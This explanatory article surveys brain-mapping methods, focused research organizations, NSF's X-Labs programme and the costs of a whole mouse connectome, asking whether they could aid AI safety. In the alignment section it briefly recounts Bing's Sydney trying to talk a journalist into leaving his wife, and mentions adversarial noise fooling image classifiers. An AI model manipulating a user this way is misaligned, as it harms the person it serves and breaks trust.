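# Focused research organizations and large brain-mapping programmes: can they speed up neuroscience enough to matter for AI safety?

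## Background: brain maps, why they are slow to make, and why AI safety researchers care

A brain is a network of cells called neurons, which signal to one another mostly across tiny junctions called synapses. A connectome is a map of the neurons in a brain, or a piece of one, and the synapses that connect them. Connectomics, the work of producing and analysing these maps, has produced few finished maps so far. Biologists published the wiring of a microscopic worm in 1986 and that of an adult fruit fly's brain in 2024. Nobody has yet mapped a whole mammal brain down to its synapses.

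Some neuroscientists and funders now argue that mapping brains much faster would help make advanced AI systems safer. They want to fund the work through new kinds of research organization and large coordinated programmes.

### How big the job is

| Animal | Neurons | Wiring mapped at synapse level |
|---|---|---|
| Worm (*C. elegans*) | 302 | Whole nervous system |
| Fruit fly | about 140,000 | Whole brain |
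| Mouse | about 70 million | Pieces of up to about a cubic millimetre, out of 500 |
| Human | 86 billion | A thin slab of cortex, about a cubic millimetre out of 1.3 million |

These are round numbers. *Network Statistics of the Whole-Brain Connectome of Drosophila* reports 139,255 neurons in the female fly's brain. Janelia's *Male CNS Connectome* describes a newer map of a male fly that also includes the nerve cord, the insect's counterpart to a spinal cord. Live Science's *New map of a male fly central nervous system* reports 166,000 neurons in that map. Mouse counts vary by strain. The usual figure of 70 million comes from Swiss mice, while *The Absolute Number of Oligodendrocytes in the Adult Mouse Brain* reports 50.5 million for C57BL/6, a common laboratory strain.

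*Barcoding Brains* (Balwit) reports that mapping the worm took more than ten years in the 1970s and 80s, and that mapping the fly also took more than ten years. The field therefore mapped about 460 times as many neurons in a similar time. The next step, to the mouse, is larger than the neuron counts suggest. A mouse has about 500 times as many neurons as a fly, but its brain is about 6,500 times the size, according to *A roadmap to scale connectomics to entire mammalian brains* (Payne, 2024), and a microscope has to cover all of that tissue. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) puts the number of connections in the human brain at more than 100 trillion.

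### From tissue to map

Making a connectome takes six steps: preparing the tissue, imaging it, aligning the images, segmenting them, proofreading the result and analysing it.

The size of a synapse determines the first two. Mineault, Zanichelli and colleagues (2024) write in *NeuroAI for AI Safety* that a mapper must resolve features of 20 to 30 nanometres, such as the gap between the two sides of a synapse. An ordinary light microscope blurs anything much smaller than about 250 nanometres because of the wavelength of light. There are two main ways round this limit.

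Electron microscopy (EM) uses electrons instead of light, so it resolves far finer detail. Technicians stain the tissue to make cell membranes stand out, then typically cut it into slices less than 100 nanometres thick, because electrons do not penetrate far. The result is a large stack of greyscale images. For the fruit fly, Davi Bock's laboratory took 21 million images, according to The Transmitter's *Inside a $19 million effort to expand connectome technology* (2026).

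Expansion microscopy leaves the microscope alone and enlarges the brain. Technicians infuse a slice of tissue with sodium acrylate, which Balwit compares to the absorbent gel in nappies. The chains of the gel carry negative charges, and when water replaces the salt around them the charges repel one another and the whole slice swells evenly, carrying its proteins with it. If it swells tenfold in every direction, a gap of 25 nanometres becomes one of 250, which a light microscope can just about see. (The volume to be imaged also grows a thousandfold, so the method does not shrink the amount of data.)

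Light does little damage to the sample, so a technician can wash out one set of fluorescent labels, apply another and image the same tissue again to map which molecules sit where. Standard EM shows the shapes of cells in greyscale and reveals little about their chemistry. But EM has the stronger track record, since both the worm and fly maps were made with it. Payne, whose organization E11 Bio is betting on expansion, wrote at the end of 2024 that the method still needed much work before it could handle large volumes of brain.

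The step after imaging is alignment, also called registration. Slices stretch, tear and shift, so software has to line up each image with its neighbours to form a single three-dimensional image.

The next step is segmentation, in which a machine-learning system identifies which points in the block belong to which neuron. This is difficult because an axon, the long fibre that carries a neuron's output, can be extremely thin and run a long way among similar fibres. An axon that crosses one millimetre of tissue at right angles to the slices passes through more than 10,000 of them, and the software can lose track of it in any one. The software makes two main kinds of mistake. A false split breaks one neuron into pieces, so the map no longer links the synapses beyond the break to the rest of the neuron. A false merge joins two neurons into one, so the map attributes each neuron's connections to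 the other as well.

Correcting those mistakes is called proofreading, and people still do much of it by eye. Analysts then identify cell types and turn the shapes into a list of which neuron connects to which, and how many synapses each connection has. The 139,255-neuron version of the fly map has about 2.7 million connections above the minimum strength its makers set.

Brain mapping is slow partly because imaging takes so long. At the fastest rate that Mineault and colleagues found reported, four electron microscopes working together could in theory image a cubic millimetre in five weeks, but they would need about 48 years for a mouse brain. Forty microscopes working in parallel would take about five years. According to the roadmap, imaging a human brain would take 50,000 microscopes running for a decade.

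Proofreading is the worse problem because it takes so much human labour. The fly brain required about 33 person-years of it, with help from a large community of volunteers. Scaling that up by Payne's factor of 6,500 gives over 200,000 person-years for the mouse. This figure is crude, since better software changes the ratio, but it is the same order of magnitude as the published estimate. *Scaling up connectomics*, a report from the British research charity Wellcome, gives roughly 100,000 person-years with the technology of its day, or ten years of work for a staff of 10,000. Wellcome therefore treats a mouse connectome as a goal for 10 to 15 years out, and one that depends on reducing the manual work. Proofreading also accounts for most of the cost, and most of the tools that the newer organizations are building target it.

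### Wiring is not activity

A connectome is made from dead tissue. It shows which neurons can signal to which, but not what any of them were doing. To learn that, researchers have to record from a living brain, using electrodes or optical methods such as calcium imaging, in which neurons light up when active.

*Functional connectomics spanning multiple areas of mouse visual cortex* (MICrONS Consortium, 2025) illustrates the difference most clearly because it covers both activity and wiring. The team recorded the activity of about 75,000 neurons in an awake mouse while it watched natural and artificial scenes. They then mapped the same piece of brain with EM, reconstructing more than 200,000 cells and half a billion synapses. For many of those neurons, researchers can now look up both what the cell responded to, which only the recordings provide, and which other cells it was wired to, which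 only the EM map provides.

Mineault and colleagues list several things that a wiring map leaves out. Most maps do not directly give the strength of each connection, and the size of a synapse in an EM image is only a rough guide to it. They also leave out the rules by which connections change as an animal learns, and neuromodulators, which are chemicals that alter how whole circuits respond. Even in the worm, which has 302 neurons and a map from 1986, activity spreads in ways that the wiring does not predict, because some neurons signal by releasing chemicals outside any synapse.

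Recordings have the opposite weakness. They usually cover a small share of a brain's neurons, and two neurons that fire together may be connected or may just receive input from the same third neuron. A wiring map narrows down the possibilities. This is why Wellcome recommends pairing any whole-mouse map with many smaller volumes in which researchers have also imaged activity or labelled molecules.

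The distinction matters for AI because different proposals need different data. A digital twin, a computer model fitted to recordings so that it predicts a brain's activity, does not need a connectome, but a simulation that rebuilds a brain cell by cell needs one and much other data.

### What AI alignment has to do with it

*Does the solution to building safe artificial intelligence lie in the brain?*, an essay in The Transmitter by one of the roadmap's authors, defines AI safety as the effort to reduce the harm that AI can do. AI alignment is the part of that effort that aims to build systems that act in line with human values, intentions and goals. The essay's example of a misaligned system is Sydney, the chat assistant in Microsoft's Bing search engine in early 2023, which declared its love to a journalist and tried to talk him into leaving his wife. The essay is mainly concerned with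 AI agents, which can do damage directly by operating computers or steering vehicles, whereas Sydney could only talk.

AI safety researchers are interested in brains because humans are the only known example of general intelligence and mostly manage to cooperate. Human perception is also hard to fool in ways that machine perception is not. If faint, carefully chosen noise is added to a photograph of a chihuahua, an image-recognition program may confidently label it a microwave oven, while a person sees no change. If researchers knew how the brain manages this, perhaps they could build the same resilience into AI. The roadmap suggests that studying the brain might also help with two other problems: getting AI systems to do what people mean rather than what they literally say, and checking from the inside that a system works as intended.

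Mineault and colleagues raise the obvious objection that humans wage war, lie and discriminate. They answer that the aim is to copy selected useful properties of the brain, not whole human minds.

A more specific version of the case concerns reward. Developers train AI models partly with reward signals. For instance, people rate a model's answers, and training pushes the model towards answers that rate well. Marblestone and Payne argue in *Mapping the Brain for Alignment* that this shapes a model's outward behaviour but seems to leave its internal drives unchanged. They point out that mammals have a more elaborate system, in which structures deep in the brain produce many reward signals, some of them competing, that push an animal towards bonding, parenting and play. No one has a full wiring diagram of those circuits for any mammal. Marblestone and Payne want to map them in several species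 with different social habits, including the monogamous prairie vole and the naked mole-rat, and look for designs that AI developers could borrow.

### The claim, link by link

Put together, the argument from faster brain mapping to safer AI has four links:

1. New kinds of organization build research tools faster than existing ones do. The main candidates are focused research organizations (FROs), which are nonprofit, startup-like teams funded for about five years to build one defined thing, and large coordinated programmes such as the NIH's BRAIN CONNECTS, which develops ways to map whole mammalian brains.
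2. Those tools yield brain data, both wiring maps and recordings, sooner than would otherwise happen.
3. The data yield knowledge that is useful for aligning AI systems.
4. The knowledge arrives before it is too late, meaning while developers can still build it into the AI systems that matter most.

The links depend on one another. Even a perfect mouse connectome in 2031 would not help AI safety if nobody could extract a usable principle from it, or if the decisive AI systems had already been built in 2028.

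Adam Marblestone and Andrew Payne assert all four in a single proposal. They ask the US Congress for $150 million over five years to set up an FRO that would map five small-mammal brains, and they write that the world is still within the "critical window" for trying new approaches to alignment. Both have a professional stake in the answer, since Marblestone runs Convergent Research, the organization that pioneered FROs, and Payne heads E11 Bio, which is one of them. They and thirteen others also wrote *NeuroAI for AI Safety*, a roadmap that Patrick Mineault led at the Amaranth Foundation, a philanthropy that funds neuroscience. The roadmap covers eight routes from brain research to safer AI, only some of which need a connectome, and recommends FROs as one of several suitable places to build tools and datasets.

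In its announcement of the first BRAIN CONNECTS grants, the NIH justifies the programme by its value for basic science and the treatment of brain disease, not for AI safety, so any benefit to AI safety would be a by-product.

The advocates do not claim that neuroscience has kept up with AI so far. In their roadmap, Mineault and colleagues accept as justified the criticism that the field has moved far too slowly to influence AI in time, and their estimates support it. They estimate that the number of neurons researchers can record at once doubles every 5.2 years with electrodes and every 1.6 years with imaging, while the computing power devoted to AI doubles every 6 to 10 months. In Asterisk's *The Sweet Lesson of Neuroscience*, Marblestone warned against overselling the study of the brain's reward circuits as a near-term path to alignment. When Patel asked him in *Adam Marblestone — AI is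 missing something fundamental about the brain* how long AI would have to take for the work to matter, he granted that it would not be very relevant if transformative AI came as early as 2027.

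## How a focused research organization works

The first step in that argument depends on the claim that some research tools arrive late because nobody has an incentive to build them. The FRO is an attempt to fix this, and the idea came out of brain mapping.

In the 2010s Adam Marblestone, Andrew Payne and Sam Rodriques all worked in Ed Boyden's laboratory at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. Marblestone told MIT (2025) that trying to start large brain-mapping projects had convinced them that medium-sized engineering teams had nowhere to get funding if they wanted to build scientific infrastructure rather than make a profit. Rodriques wrote the last chapter of his 2019 PhD thesis about the problem. As a fellow of the Federation of American Scientists (FAS), a policy organization, Marblestone then interviewed scientists in dozens of other fields and found the same funding gap.

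They took the idea to the government first. Rodriques and Marblestone (2020), in *Focused Research Organizations to Accelerate Science, Technology, and Medicine*, asked the next US administration to create 16 FROs in four years for about $1 billion. Brain mapping came first on their list of suitable fields. Federal agencies were not ready to try this until philanthropists had tested it, as Correa (2026), in *Scaling Team Science is the Important Experiment We Need*, recalls. (Daniel Correa runs FAS and championed the proposal at the time.)

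So the founders turned to donors. In 2021 Marblestone, Anastasia Gamick and Tom Kalil, a former White House technology official, founded Convergent Research, a nonprofit that sets up FROs. Schmidt Futures (2021), a philanthropic organization, announced it as the first initiative of a new network. Convergent helped launch two FROs that year: Payne's E11 Bio and Cultivarium, which makes unfamiliar microbes easier to work with.

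### Why universities and companies leave the gap

University scientists advance by publishing papers under their own names and winning the next grant. A tool that takes fifteen people five years to engineer gives each of them little to publish along the way, and credit is hard to assign. University labs are also poorly staffed for such projects because they rely on graduate students and postdocs, who leave. The Institute for Progress' *How X-Labs Can Unleash AI-Driven Scientific Breakthroughs* argues that this favours training over continuity and specialist skill.

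Companies are good at teamwork, but they need something to sell. If a firm builds a dataset and lets every laboratory use it for free, most of the benefit goes to others. Economists call such things public goods, and markets supply too few of them.

Both problems occur in Cultivarium's field, where biologists who engineer microbes mostly use a few well-understood species, although others might suit a given job better. In *These ‘focused research organizations’ are taking on gaps in scientific discovery*, Marblestone explains why this persists. An academic who takes on a new organism waits a long time for the first good paper, and so for the next grant. A company that must ship a product within a few years chooses the familiar organism because it carries the least risk.

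The White House's *Science A New Golden Age* (2026) urges federal agencies to fund "mission-driven research organizations" and gives connectomics as an example. According to a passage of the report quoted in Neurotech Futures' *Funding and Framing Impact in the Neuro Frontier* (2026), mapping a mammal's brain calls for a sustained engineering team rather than a student on a three-year cycle, and no single biotechnology company could capture the benefits.

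One older arrangement that handles some work of this kind is the ARPA programme, named after the US defence research agency DARPA and its imitators. A programme manager chooses a goal and pays teams at existing universities and companies to work on separate parts of it. In an FRO, everybody works full-time for one new employer on one project. Rodriques and Marblestone expected this to keep people's incentives closer to the goal, since a contractor's staff still answer to their own university or firm. They also thought an FRO could be the second stage of a DARPA-like programme.

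A focused research organization (FRO) is far smaller than a big-science project such as the Human Genome Project or the particle accelerators at CERN. Wu (2023), in *Focused Research Organizations*, suggests that society may fund only one or two projects of that size per generation, while mid-sized problems are plentiful. An FRO can also prepare for big science by making a technique cheap enough for a government to use at scale. This is the main idea in brain mapping. Marblestone and Gamick, in *Field Notes on Moving Focused Research Organizations Forward* (2025), list adoption by a larger connectome project as one way for an FRO's technology to spread. A brain-mapping FRO may therefore succeed by developing a cheaper method, but someone else would still have to pay to map a whole brain.

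### What counts as an FRO-shaped problem

The founders say that most science fails their test for what suits a focused research organization. *A New Model for Science* (2022), published by the British think tank The Entrepreneurs Network, divides the test into three parts: the project must be too big for one academic lab, too complex for a loose collaboration of several labs, and not profitable enough for a startup or a corporate research department.

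Convergent Research's *Get involved* describes the near misses that its staff see most often:

- A lab wants to do what it already does, with more money.
- Twenty excellent researchers want to share a building and pursue their own projects.
- A startup would like donations in place of investment.
- A team wants to attack the biggest intellectual problem in its field head-on.

The last one is there because Convergent wants FROs to build things that speed up everybody's work, which are often unglamorous, rather than take on the biggest problem directly. In an interview with Correa, FAS's *NSF Plans to Supercharge FRO-style Independent Labs*, Marblestone advises would-be founders to say what they will build and why it would be massively better than what exists, rather than propose to investigate a question or solve a general area.

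A cheaper way to trace neurons passes the test easily, and so does a map of the brain's reward circuits. Working out which features of those circuits would make an AI system safer fails, because it is an open research question. If brain maps are to help with alignment, FROs can supply the data, but other people will have to interpret it, and they will need funding too.

### From bottleneck to exit

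An FRO begins with a search for a bottleneck. Convergent's staff interview scientists, run workshops and commission white papers, then publish the results as a "Gap Map" of missing capabilities. Marblestone and Gamick guess that science currently has 100 to 200 gaps suited to an FRO. They found that scientists rarely volunteer such ideas unless someone makes a credible offer to fund them, because they are always busy with experiments and papers.

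A team with an idea sends Convergent a proposal of a few pages. Staff discuss it with specialists and then check whether any donor in their network is interested, because Convergent matches teams with donors rather than funding FROs directly. If a donor is interested, the founders write a long technical proposal with milestones and a plan for getting the results into use, and outside experts review it. Convergent also considers whether the technology could do harm, and says it has ruled out three or four potential FROs on those grounds.

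The founding team usually includes a chief executive and a technical lead, as in a startup, and hires engineers and scientists at competitive salaries. Marblestone worried at first that nobody would join, since an FRO offers neither academic tenure nor shares in a company. He and Gamick say recruitment has gone well, although technology companies still outbid FROs for some senior people. They try to raise as much of the budget as possible before starting, because a fast-moving team has trouble raising more partway through.

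Many early proposals copied DARPA's contracts and fixed numerical targets years ahead. Convergent has since moved away from this. Marblestone and Gamick now recommend one clear long-term aim (a "North Star"), intermediate goals that can change, and near-term tasks that the team revises several times a year. They keep some go/no-go points, where a team tests the project's premise and may abandon the project. They also advise founders to hire executive coaches and managers from industry early, since graduate school teaches scientists little about running a large project.

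Convergent asks each team to plan from the start how it will end. Marblestone and Gamick sort the options by web address, with ".org" for a lasting foundation, ".gov" for a state-supported service and ".com" for a company. An FRO may also release its tools and close. Under the 2020 memo, an FRO could be renewed only if an extension would achieve as much as the original investment. Rodriques has since relaxed his view, and told FAS that it is fine for a mission to take three years or seven.

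By December 2025 a few FROs had turned into new nonprofits. The largest commercial offshoot so far is Merge Labs, which has roots in the brain-interface FRO Forest Neurotech. Neurotech Futures reports that Merge Labs launched in 2026 with $252 million.

### What one costs

Published figures for the budget and duration of a typical FRO differ. The 2020 memo gives $25 million to $75 million over five to seven years. Marblestone and Gamick, writing after about ten FROs had launched, give $20 million to $50 million over three to seven years, with 10 to 30 full-time staff. Neurotech Futures gives $50 million to $100 million over five to seven years.

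Convergent Research has secured almost $400 million since 2021 for almost a dozen FROs, according to its *About us* page. That is about $35 million each, or somewhat less if the total also covers Convergent's own running costs. A dozen FROs at Neurotech Futures' lowest price would have needed $600 million. So Marblestone and Gamick's range looks right for the FROs that exist, and the 2020 range was a plan.

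The sources differ less on duration. Five years falls within every range, and the University of Glasgow's *Focused Research Organisations* (2025) gives it as the average. At the memo's rate of $5 million to $15 million a year, an FRO gets roughly ten times as much as a typical academic grant provides.

The $150 million that Marblestone and Payne want from Congress is unusually large by this standard, at three times the top of the range Marblestone now gives.

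### The record so far

Convergent had launched ten FROs by the end of 2025 and launched two more, both British, in April 2026. A few others, such as Bind Research in the UK, have started without Convergent.

The result that advocates cite most often comes from the Parallel Squared Technology Institute, an FRO that works on proteomics, the large-scale measurement of the proteins in a sample. Marblestone told FAS that FROs had improved the cost-performance of proteomics 27-fold, which Correa describes as a 27-fold reduction in cost. In their field notes, Marblestone and Gamick say that the institute described methods for running nearly 30 times as many samples in parallel. These are probably three descriptions of one result, and the last is the most concrete. Running 27 samples at once saves a lot of machine time, but it cuts the cost of each sample 27-fold only if machine time is nearly all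 of that cost. The gain in throughput is impressive, but the saving for an ordinary laboratory may be smaller.

Other FROs have released datasets and software. One dataset is the largest map yet of which drugs act on which targets in the body, including unintended ones. [C]Worthy, which studies the removal of carbon dioxide by the oceans, produced a global atlas of how well making seawater more alkaline would work in different places. Cultivarium has released software that uses a microbe's genome to predict the conditions it needs.

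Lean, a language in which a computer can check mathematical proofs, has probably had the most influence. Google DeepMind used it in 2024 to reach silver-medal standard on problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad, and several companies now build AI for mathematics on top of it. However, Lean existed before the FRO that now develops it. Marblestone and Gamick write that they identified it as a useful platform during Convergent's early roadmapping. Lean is therefore good evidence that an FRO can strengthen a promising tool, but weaker evidence that an FRO can invent one.

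Marblestone told MIT that the first tools show FROs are effective, "because no other entity could have released these tools". This is the most important claim for the first link, but a list of outputs cannot establish it. To know whether FROs are faster, we would need to know what the same people would have done with the same money elsewhere.

As of December 2026, nobody appears to have published an independent evaluation of the FRO model or a comparison of FROs with similar projects funded in other ways. Nearly all the figures above come from people who invented FROs, run them or campaigned for them. The closest to an outside study is Gemma Milne's project at the University of Glasgow, in partnership with Convergent's UK arm. She is following the first British cohort through interviews and documents to study how such organizations form and which British rules hinder them. The project has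 no comparison group.

There is better evidence about a related model. The Howard Hughes Medical Institute funds individual biologists for seven years or more and largely lets them pursue their own interests. *The $1.5 Billion Fairy Tale* (Pacheco-Torgal, 2026) reports that this produced nearly twice as many highly cited articles as standard funding. But this is weak evidence about FROs, which hire a team to build one thing.

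Convergent could make a fair comparison by tracking the proposals that passed expert review but never found a donor, to see whether anyone built the tool anyway and how long it took. With a dozen FROs in nearly as many fields, the statistics would be poor, but even a handful of cases would show whether the "no other entity" claim holds up.

### Objections and replies

A fixed plan can commit a team to the wrong approach. An FRO hires people for a particular technical method, and if another overtakes it in the third year, the team still has strong reasons to carry on. E11 Bio, which relies on expansion microscopy, faces this risk. Convergent has sensibly responded by moving away from rigid milestones, but when a team can revise its goals several times a year, donors learn less from whether it meets them. Convergent sits on FRO boards partly to hold teams to the milestones that matter, though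 it also raised their money and wants them to succeed.

The objection that FROs depend on donors is harder to answer. Convergent points out that more than 30 individuals and institutions have contributed, which protects the portfolio as a whole. But a single FRO is more exposed, because it typically needs an anchor donor who gives $10 million or more. An idea that attracts no donor does not go ahead, however good it is. Rodriques himself calls the process a somewhat ad hoc form of matchmaking and hopes that government money will make it more predictable.

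The donor list also matters when weighing the case for brain research as a route to AI safety. It includes the Amaranth Foundation, the source of the *NeuroAI for AI Safety* roadmap, as well as the OpenAI Foundation and the Survival and Flourishing Fund. The people who recommend, fund and run FROs are therefore a fairly small group, though this doesn't make the roadmap wrong.

An FRO's datasets also need hosting, and its software needs maintenance, long after its five-year budget has run out. Rodriques and Marblestone foresaw this in 2020 and suggested dedicated facilities to maintain what FROs leave behind, but nobody has promised to pay for them. Convergent now has each FRO recruit a committee of experts to help get its results into use. Turning an FRO into a company is in tension with its original aim of making a public good. Convergent says that academics and nonprofits will keep free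 research use of any FRO's intellectual property, whatever the commercial plan. The first FROs are only now reaching this stage, so the exit plans are mostly untested.

The Good Science Project, a group that studies research funding, argues that a portfolio in which everything succeeds is probably too incremental to be worth much. Marblestone and Gamick describe how an FRO project is abandoned, but they don't name one that failed in their account of the first four years. Perhaps none has, since they are all young, or perhaps failure is hard to admit, which the Good Science Project says is true even at DARPA. A public list of FROs that missed their aims, with reasons, would add more to the model's credibility than another success story.

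Marblestone's general reply, as he told MIT, is that people should judge FROs over periods closer to ten years, and by whether they lead to companies, partnerships and lasting institutions as well as by their tools. That is reasonable for infrastructure, which takes years to attract users, but it means the FROs launched in 2021 would be judged in about 2031. That is late for anyone who wants to know now whether FROs can speed up research for AI safety. Rodriques, who is more cautious than many of the model's supporters, told FAS that it is "still an experiment, or really many experiments".

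### Governments take it up

Britain moved first, through its Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), which the government set up to fund risky research. ARIA paid Convergent to run a six-month residency for would-be FRO founders. Nearly 100 teams applied and five took part, with ideas ranging from sharing environmental data to hardware for governing AI systems. In April 2026 Convergent Research (2026) and ARIA announced two FROs from the programme: Meridial, which aims to map connectivity in living brains, and Echo Labs, which works on ecology. Brief Glance's *UK Unveils New Frontier for Science with ARIA-Backed Research Hubs* (2026) puts ARIA's contribution at £21 million for the pair. An even split would give each less than Convergent's usual minimum, so they may need other donors.

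The US National Science Foundation (NSF) is planning a much larger programme. In December 2025 it announced Tech Labs, which would fund independent research teams outside universities, and asked for comments (NSF, 2025). Zhang (2025), in *NSF to Issue Large, ‘Flexible’ Grants to Nontraditional Teams*, reported awards of $10 million to $50 million a year for at least four years. In May 2026 NSF relaunched the programme as X-Labs, with $1.5 billion over ten years. Caleb Watney of the Institute for Progress had earlier used the same name in a proposal for 25 federally funded labs. Some of these would resemble FROs, some would be open-ended institutes, and some would set up other research organizations, as Convergent does.

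R&D World's *NSF's $1.5 billion X-Labs initiative promises flexibility but leaves key questions unanswered* describes up to three phases for an X-Lab. In Phase 0, a team gets up to $1.5 million and nine months to organize itself and write a plan. Teams that pass get $10 million to $50 million a year for two to three years, and can get the same again after another review. A team that completes all three phases would therefore receive between $40 million and $300 million. The low end is an ordinary FRO budget, but the high end is several times larger, and NSF could afford only five labs at that price.

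NSF chose five topics for 2026.

| Topic | Opened | What teams would build |
|---|---|---|
| Scientific Instrumentation for Sensing and Imaging | May | New scientific instruments, including AI-driven imaging |
| Quantum Systems: Interconnects and Integrated Photonics | May | Parts that link quantum devices together |
| Super Intelligence for Physical Systems (at first "Artificial Intelligence for Physical Systems") | September | Robots, sensors and other machines that learn in the physical world |
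| From Sequence to Function | October | Proteins and genomes with predictable behaviour |
| Computation at the Limit of Physics | November | Much more energy-efficient computing |

No X-Lab exists yet. NSF originally hoped to pick teams in the first half of 2026, then set the start of Phase 0 for December. On 3 December, NSF's programme page listed no awards. Teams have until 8 February 2027 to submit proposals for the "From Sequence to Function" topic, according to the University of Colorado Boulder's *NSF X-Labs Initiative*. R&D World found in July that NSF had not yet written the criteria for moving teams from Phase 0 to Phase 1. It also found that officials answered many questions about intellectual property by saying they would work it out with each team.

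The programme also differs from the FRO model in what it rewards. NSF wants teams to go beyond publications and datasets and produce commercially viable platforms that private investors will take over. Rodriques had instead advised backing work that is far from any market or free for all to use, because the private sector already covers the rest. Adam Russell, who runs X-Labs, told Ruiz (*A New Model for Science Funding*, 2026) that he had long been interested in betting on teams rather than projects. Funding an FRO also means betting on a team, but the project comes first.

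Some scientists fear that X-Labs will take money from ordinary research. Inna Vishik, a physicist at the University of California, Davis, welcomed the plan but told The Scientist she hoped it would not "cannibalize" basic science. Correa answers that X-Labs takes about 2 percent of NSF's budget, and that the money comes from a directorate Congress created for such experiments.

In an essay in *Science*, as summarized by Pacheco-Torgal, Pierre Azoulay of MIT argued that institutes with block funding still have bureaucracy and can create new hierarchies and concentrate power. Grants, in his view, leave scientists free to move and give them several places to apply. This objection is strongest for permanent institutes. An FRO that actually closes after five years has little time to become entrenched, which is a good reason to take the closing date seriously. But its staff still give up the independence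 of a personal grant and depend on one employer while the FRO lasts.

None of the five topics is about the brain. A team with a new microscope for brain tissue might fit under sensing and imaging, but a team mapping a connectome might not, because a connectome is a dataset and NSF has said it wants more than datasets. The White House named brain mapping as a model case for organizations of this kind, but the largest federal programme for them has not yet set aside money for brain mapping. In September NSF asked the public to suggest further topics by 30 October, and by early December it had not announced any.

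## What a whole mouse connectome costs and where the money goes

With the methods of 2023, an electron microscopy map of one mouse brain would have cost roughly $8 billion to $22 billion, mostly in wages for proofreaders. The figures behind that range come from a 2023 report for Wellcome by Gregory Jefferis and four colleagues, which is the starting point for most arguments about the price of brain mapping. BlueSci's *Mental maps* describes the report as a synthesis of the opinions of 50 experts, so the range is an informed guess.

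### The 2023 estimate, step by step

Payne adapted the report's cost breakdown for his roadmap. Schons, in *Building Brains on a Computer*, gives several of the same figures and some of the assumptions behind them. (Max Schons is a physician who led a 2025 study of brain emulation, the attempt to run a working copy of a brain on a computer.)

| Step | Cost | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Imaging | $200–300 million | 5 years, with 20 electron microscopes |
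| Alignment and segmentation | $800 million | 2 years |
| Proofreading | $7–21 billion | 7–15 years |
| Storing the raw images | more than $1 billion | not stated |

Payne's proofreading figures are inconsistent. He gives $2 billion a year for 7 to 15 years, which comes to $14 billion to $30 billion, but he puts the total at $7 billion to $21 billion. Schons has the same total, so the yearly rate is probably the mistake. The total works out to $1 billion a year over 7 years or $1.4 billion a year over 15, so someone may have rounded up. The project's steps must overlap, because Payne's longest times add up to 22 years and Schons gives a maximum of 17 for the whole project.

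The workload is less certain than the price. Wellcome's report puts it at 100,000 person-years, but *MoGen* (Rieger, Lueckmann and colleagues at Google, 2026) cites the same report for 300,000 and calls that the lower estimate. They cannot both be the low end. At $70,000 per person-year, 100,000 person-years comes to $7 billion and 300,000 comes to $21 billion. The likeliest explanation, though only a guess from this arithmetic, is that the range is 100,000 to 300,000 person-years and *MoGen* used the top of it.

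A person-year is about 2,000 working hours, so the low figure allows just under three hours for each of the mouse's 70 million neurons, and the high figure allows about eight and a half. Reported times per neuron vary widely. UKRI's *First map of every neuron in an adult fly brain* reports 33 person-years of work, which is about half an hour per neuron. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition* reports that expert reviewers spent over 3.5 hours per neuron in a cubic millimetre of human cortex. Schons, however, writes that a mouse neuron can take 40 hours or more.

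At 40 hours per neuron, proofreading a whole mouse brain would take 1.4 million person-years and cost nearly $100 billion. The gap probably reflects how much of each cell people correct. Most long axons leave a cubic-millimetre block, so people proofreading a block that size correct only the part of each axon inside it. For a whole-brain map, they would have to follow every axon to its end. The 2023 estimate may therefore have been too low for a fully corrected map.

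The imaging figure depends on fast microscopes. Twenty machines running for five years would each have to image five cubic millimetres a year, twice the best rate in the *NeuroAI for AI Safety* roadmap.

The cost of storage depends on the image resolution. Each point in the image represents a cube of tissue about 10 nanometres on a side. About 100,000 of these cubes fit along a millimetre, so a cubic millimetre contains 10<sup>15</sup>, which at one byte per point is one petabyte. A mouse brain of 500 cubic millimetres therefore takes 500 petabytes, the figure Schons gives. Payne wants to avoid most of this cost by processing images as they arrive and keeping only a compressed version. The drawback is that nobody could later run better software on the full images, and the software has been improving quickly.

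### The arithmetic of a bottleneck

Payne's claim that proofreading accounts for more than 95 percent of the total is true only at the high end of the cost range. If imaging, alignment and segmentation together cost $1.1 billion, proofreading is 95 percent of the total when it costs $21 billion and 86 percent when it costs $7 billion. Adding $1 billion for storage lowers these shares to 91 and 77 percent.

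Suppose proofreading accounts for 95 percent of the project's cost. Making every other step free would save 5 percent, while eliminating proofreading would make the project 20 times cheaper. Even without proofreading, the other steps would have to become five times cheaper to reach the 100-fold cut that E11 Bio is aiming for.

More generally, if proofreading becomes *p* times cheaper and the other steps become *q* times cheaper, the new cost is

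95/*p* + 5/*q*.

Raising *p* from 1 to 10 cuts the total cost from 100 units to 14.5. Raising it to 100 cuts the total to about 6, and further increases save almost nothing. The possible savings also depend on proofreading's starting share of the cost. If it is 86 units rather than 95, eliminating proofreading makes the map about seven times cheaper instead of 20.

### Why a small error rate ruins a large map

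Connectomics teams measure segmentation partly by error-free run length, the average distance someone can follow a neuron through the automatic reconstruction before hitting a false split or a false merge. They calculate it by dividing the total length of wiring by the number of errors. Rieger and colleagues report a best result of 0.76 errors per millimetre of axon on one block of mouse cortex, or a run length of about 1.3 millimetres.

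Mouse axons can reach targets many millimetres from the cell body, and they branch on the way. If errors fall at random at a rate of *r* per millimetre, the chance that an axon of length *L* has none is e<sup>−*rL*</sup>. At 0.76 errors per millimetre, a one-millimetre axon has a 47 percent chance of having no errors, and a ten-millimetre axon has a chance of about 1 in 2,000. To get nine out of ten ten-millimetre axons right, errors would have to be about 70 times rarer, averaging one every 95 millimetres. The formula is only a rough guide, because real errors cluster where axons are thinnest or where slices are damaged, but the chance of an error-free axon still falls very steeply with length.

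The damage an error does depends on where it is. A split near the tip of an axon loses a few synapses, while a split near the cell body loses almost all of them. Merges can be worse because they chain. If neuron A merges with B, and B merges with C, the map shows one cell where there were three. If the software falsely joined the average neuron to two others at random, about 80 percent of all neurons would end up in a single tangle. Designers therefore often set their software to leave neurons in pieces when a join is uncertain, which gives proofreaders more splits to repair but fewer tangles.

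Errors on the two sides of a synapse also compound. An entry in the list of connections is correct only if the software has traced both the axon and the receiving branch back to the right cells. If it traces each side correctly 90 percent of the time, and the errors are independent, 19 percent of the connections are wrong.

### How far AI has cut the work

The largest reported improvement is from PATHFINDER, which Google Research released in May 2025. It breaks the image into fragments much smaller than a neuron, then finds possible ways to join them. A classifier called SHAPE scores each possible join by how plausible the resulting shape is, given how real neurons branch, bend and taper. A search then picks the best overall set of joins.

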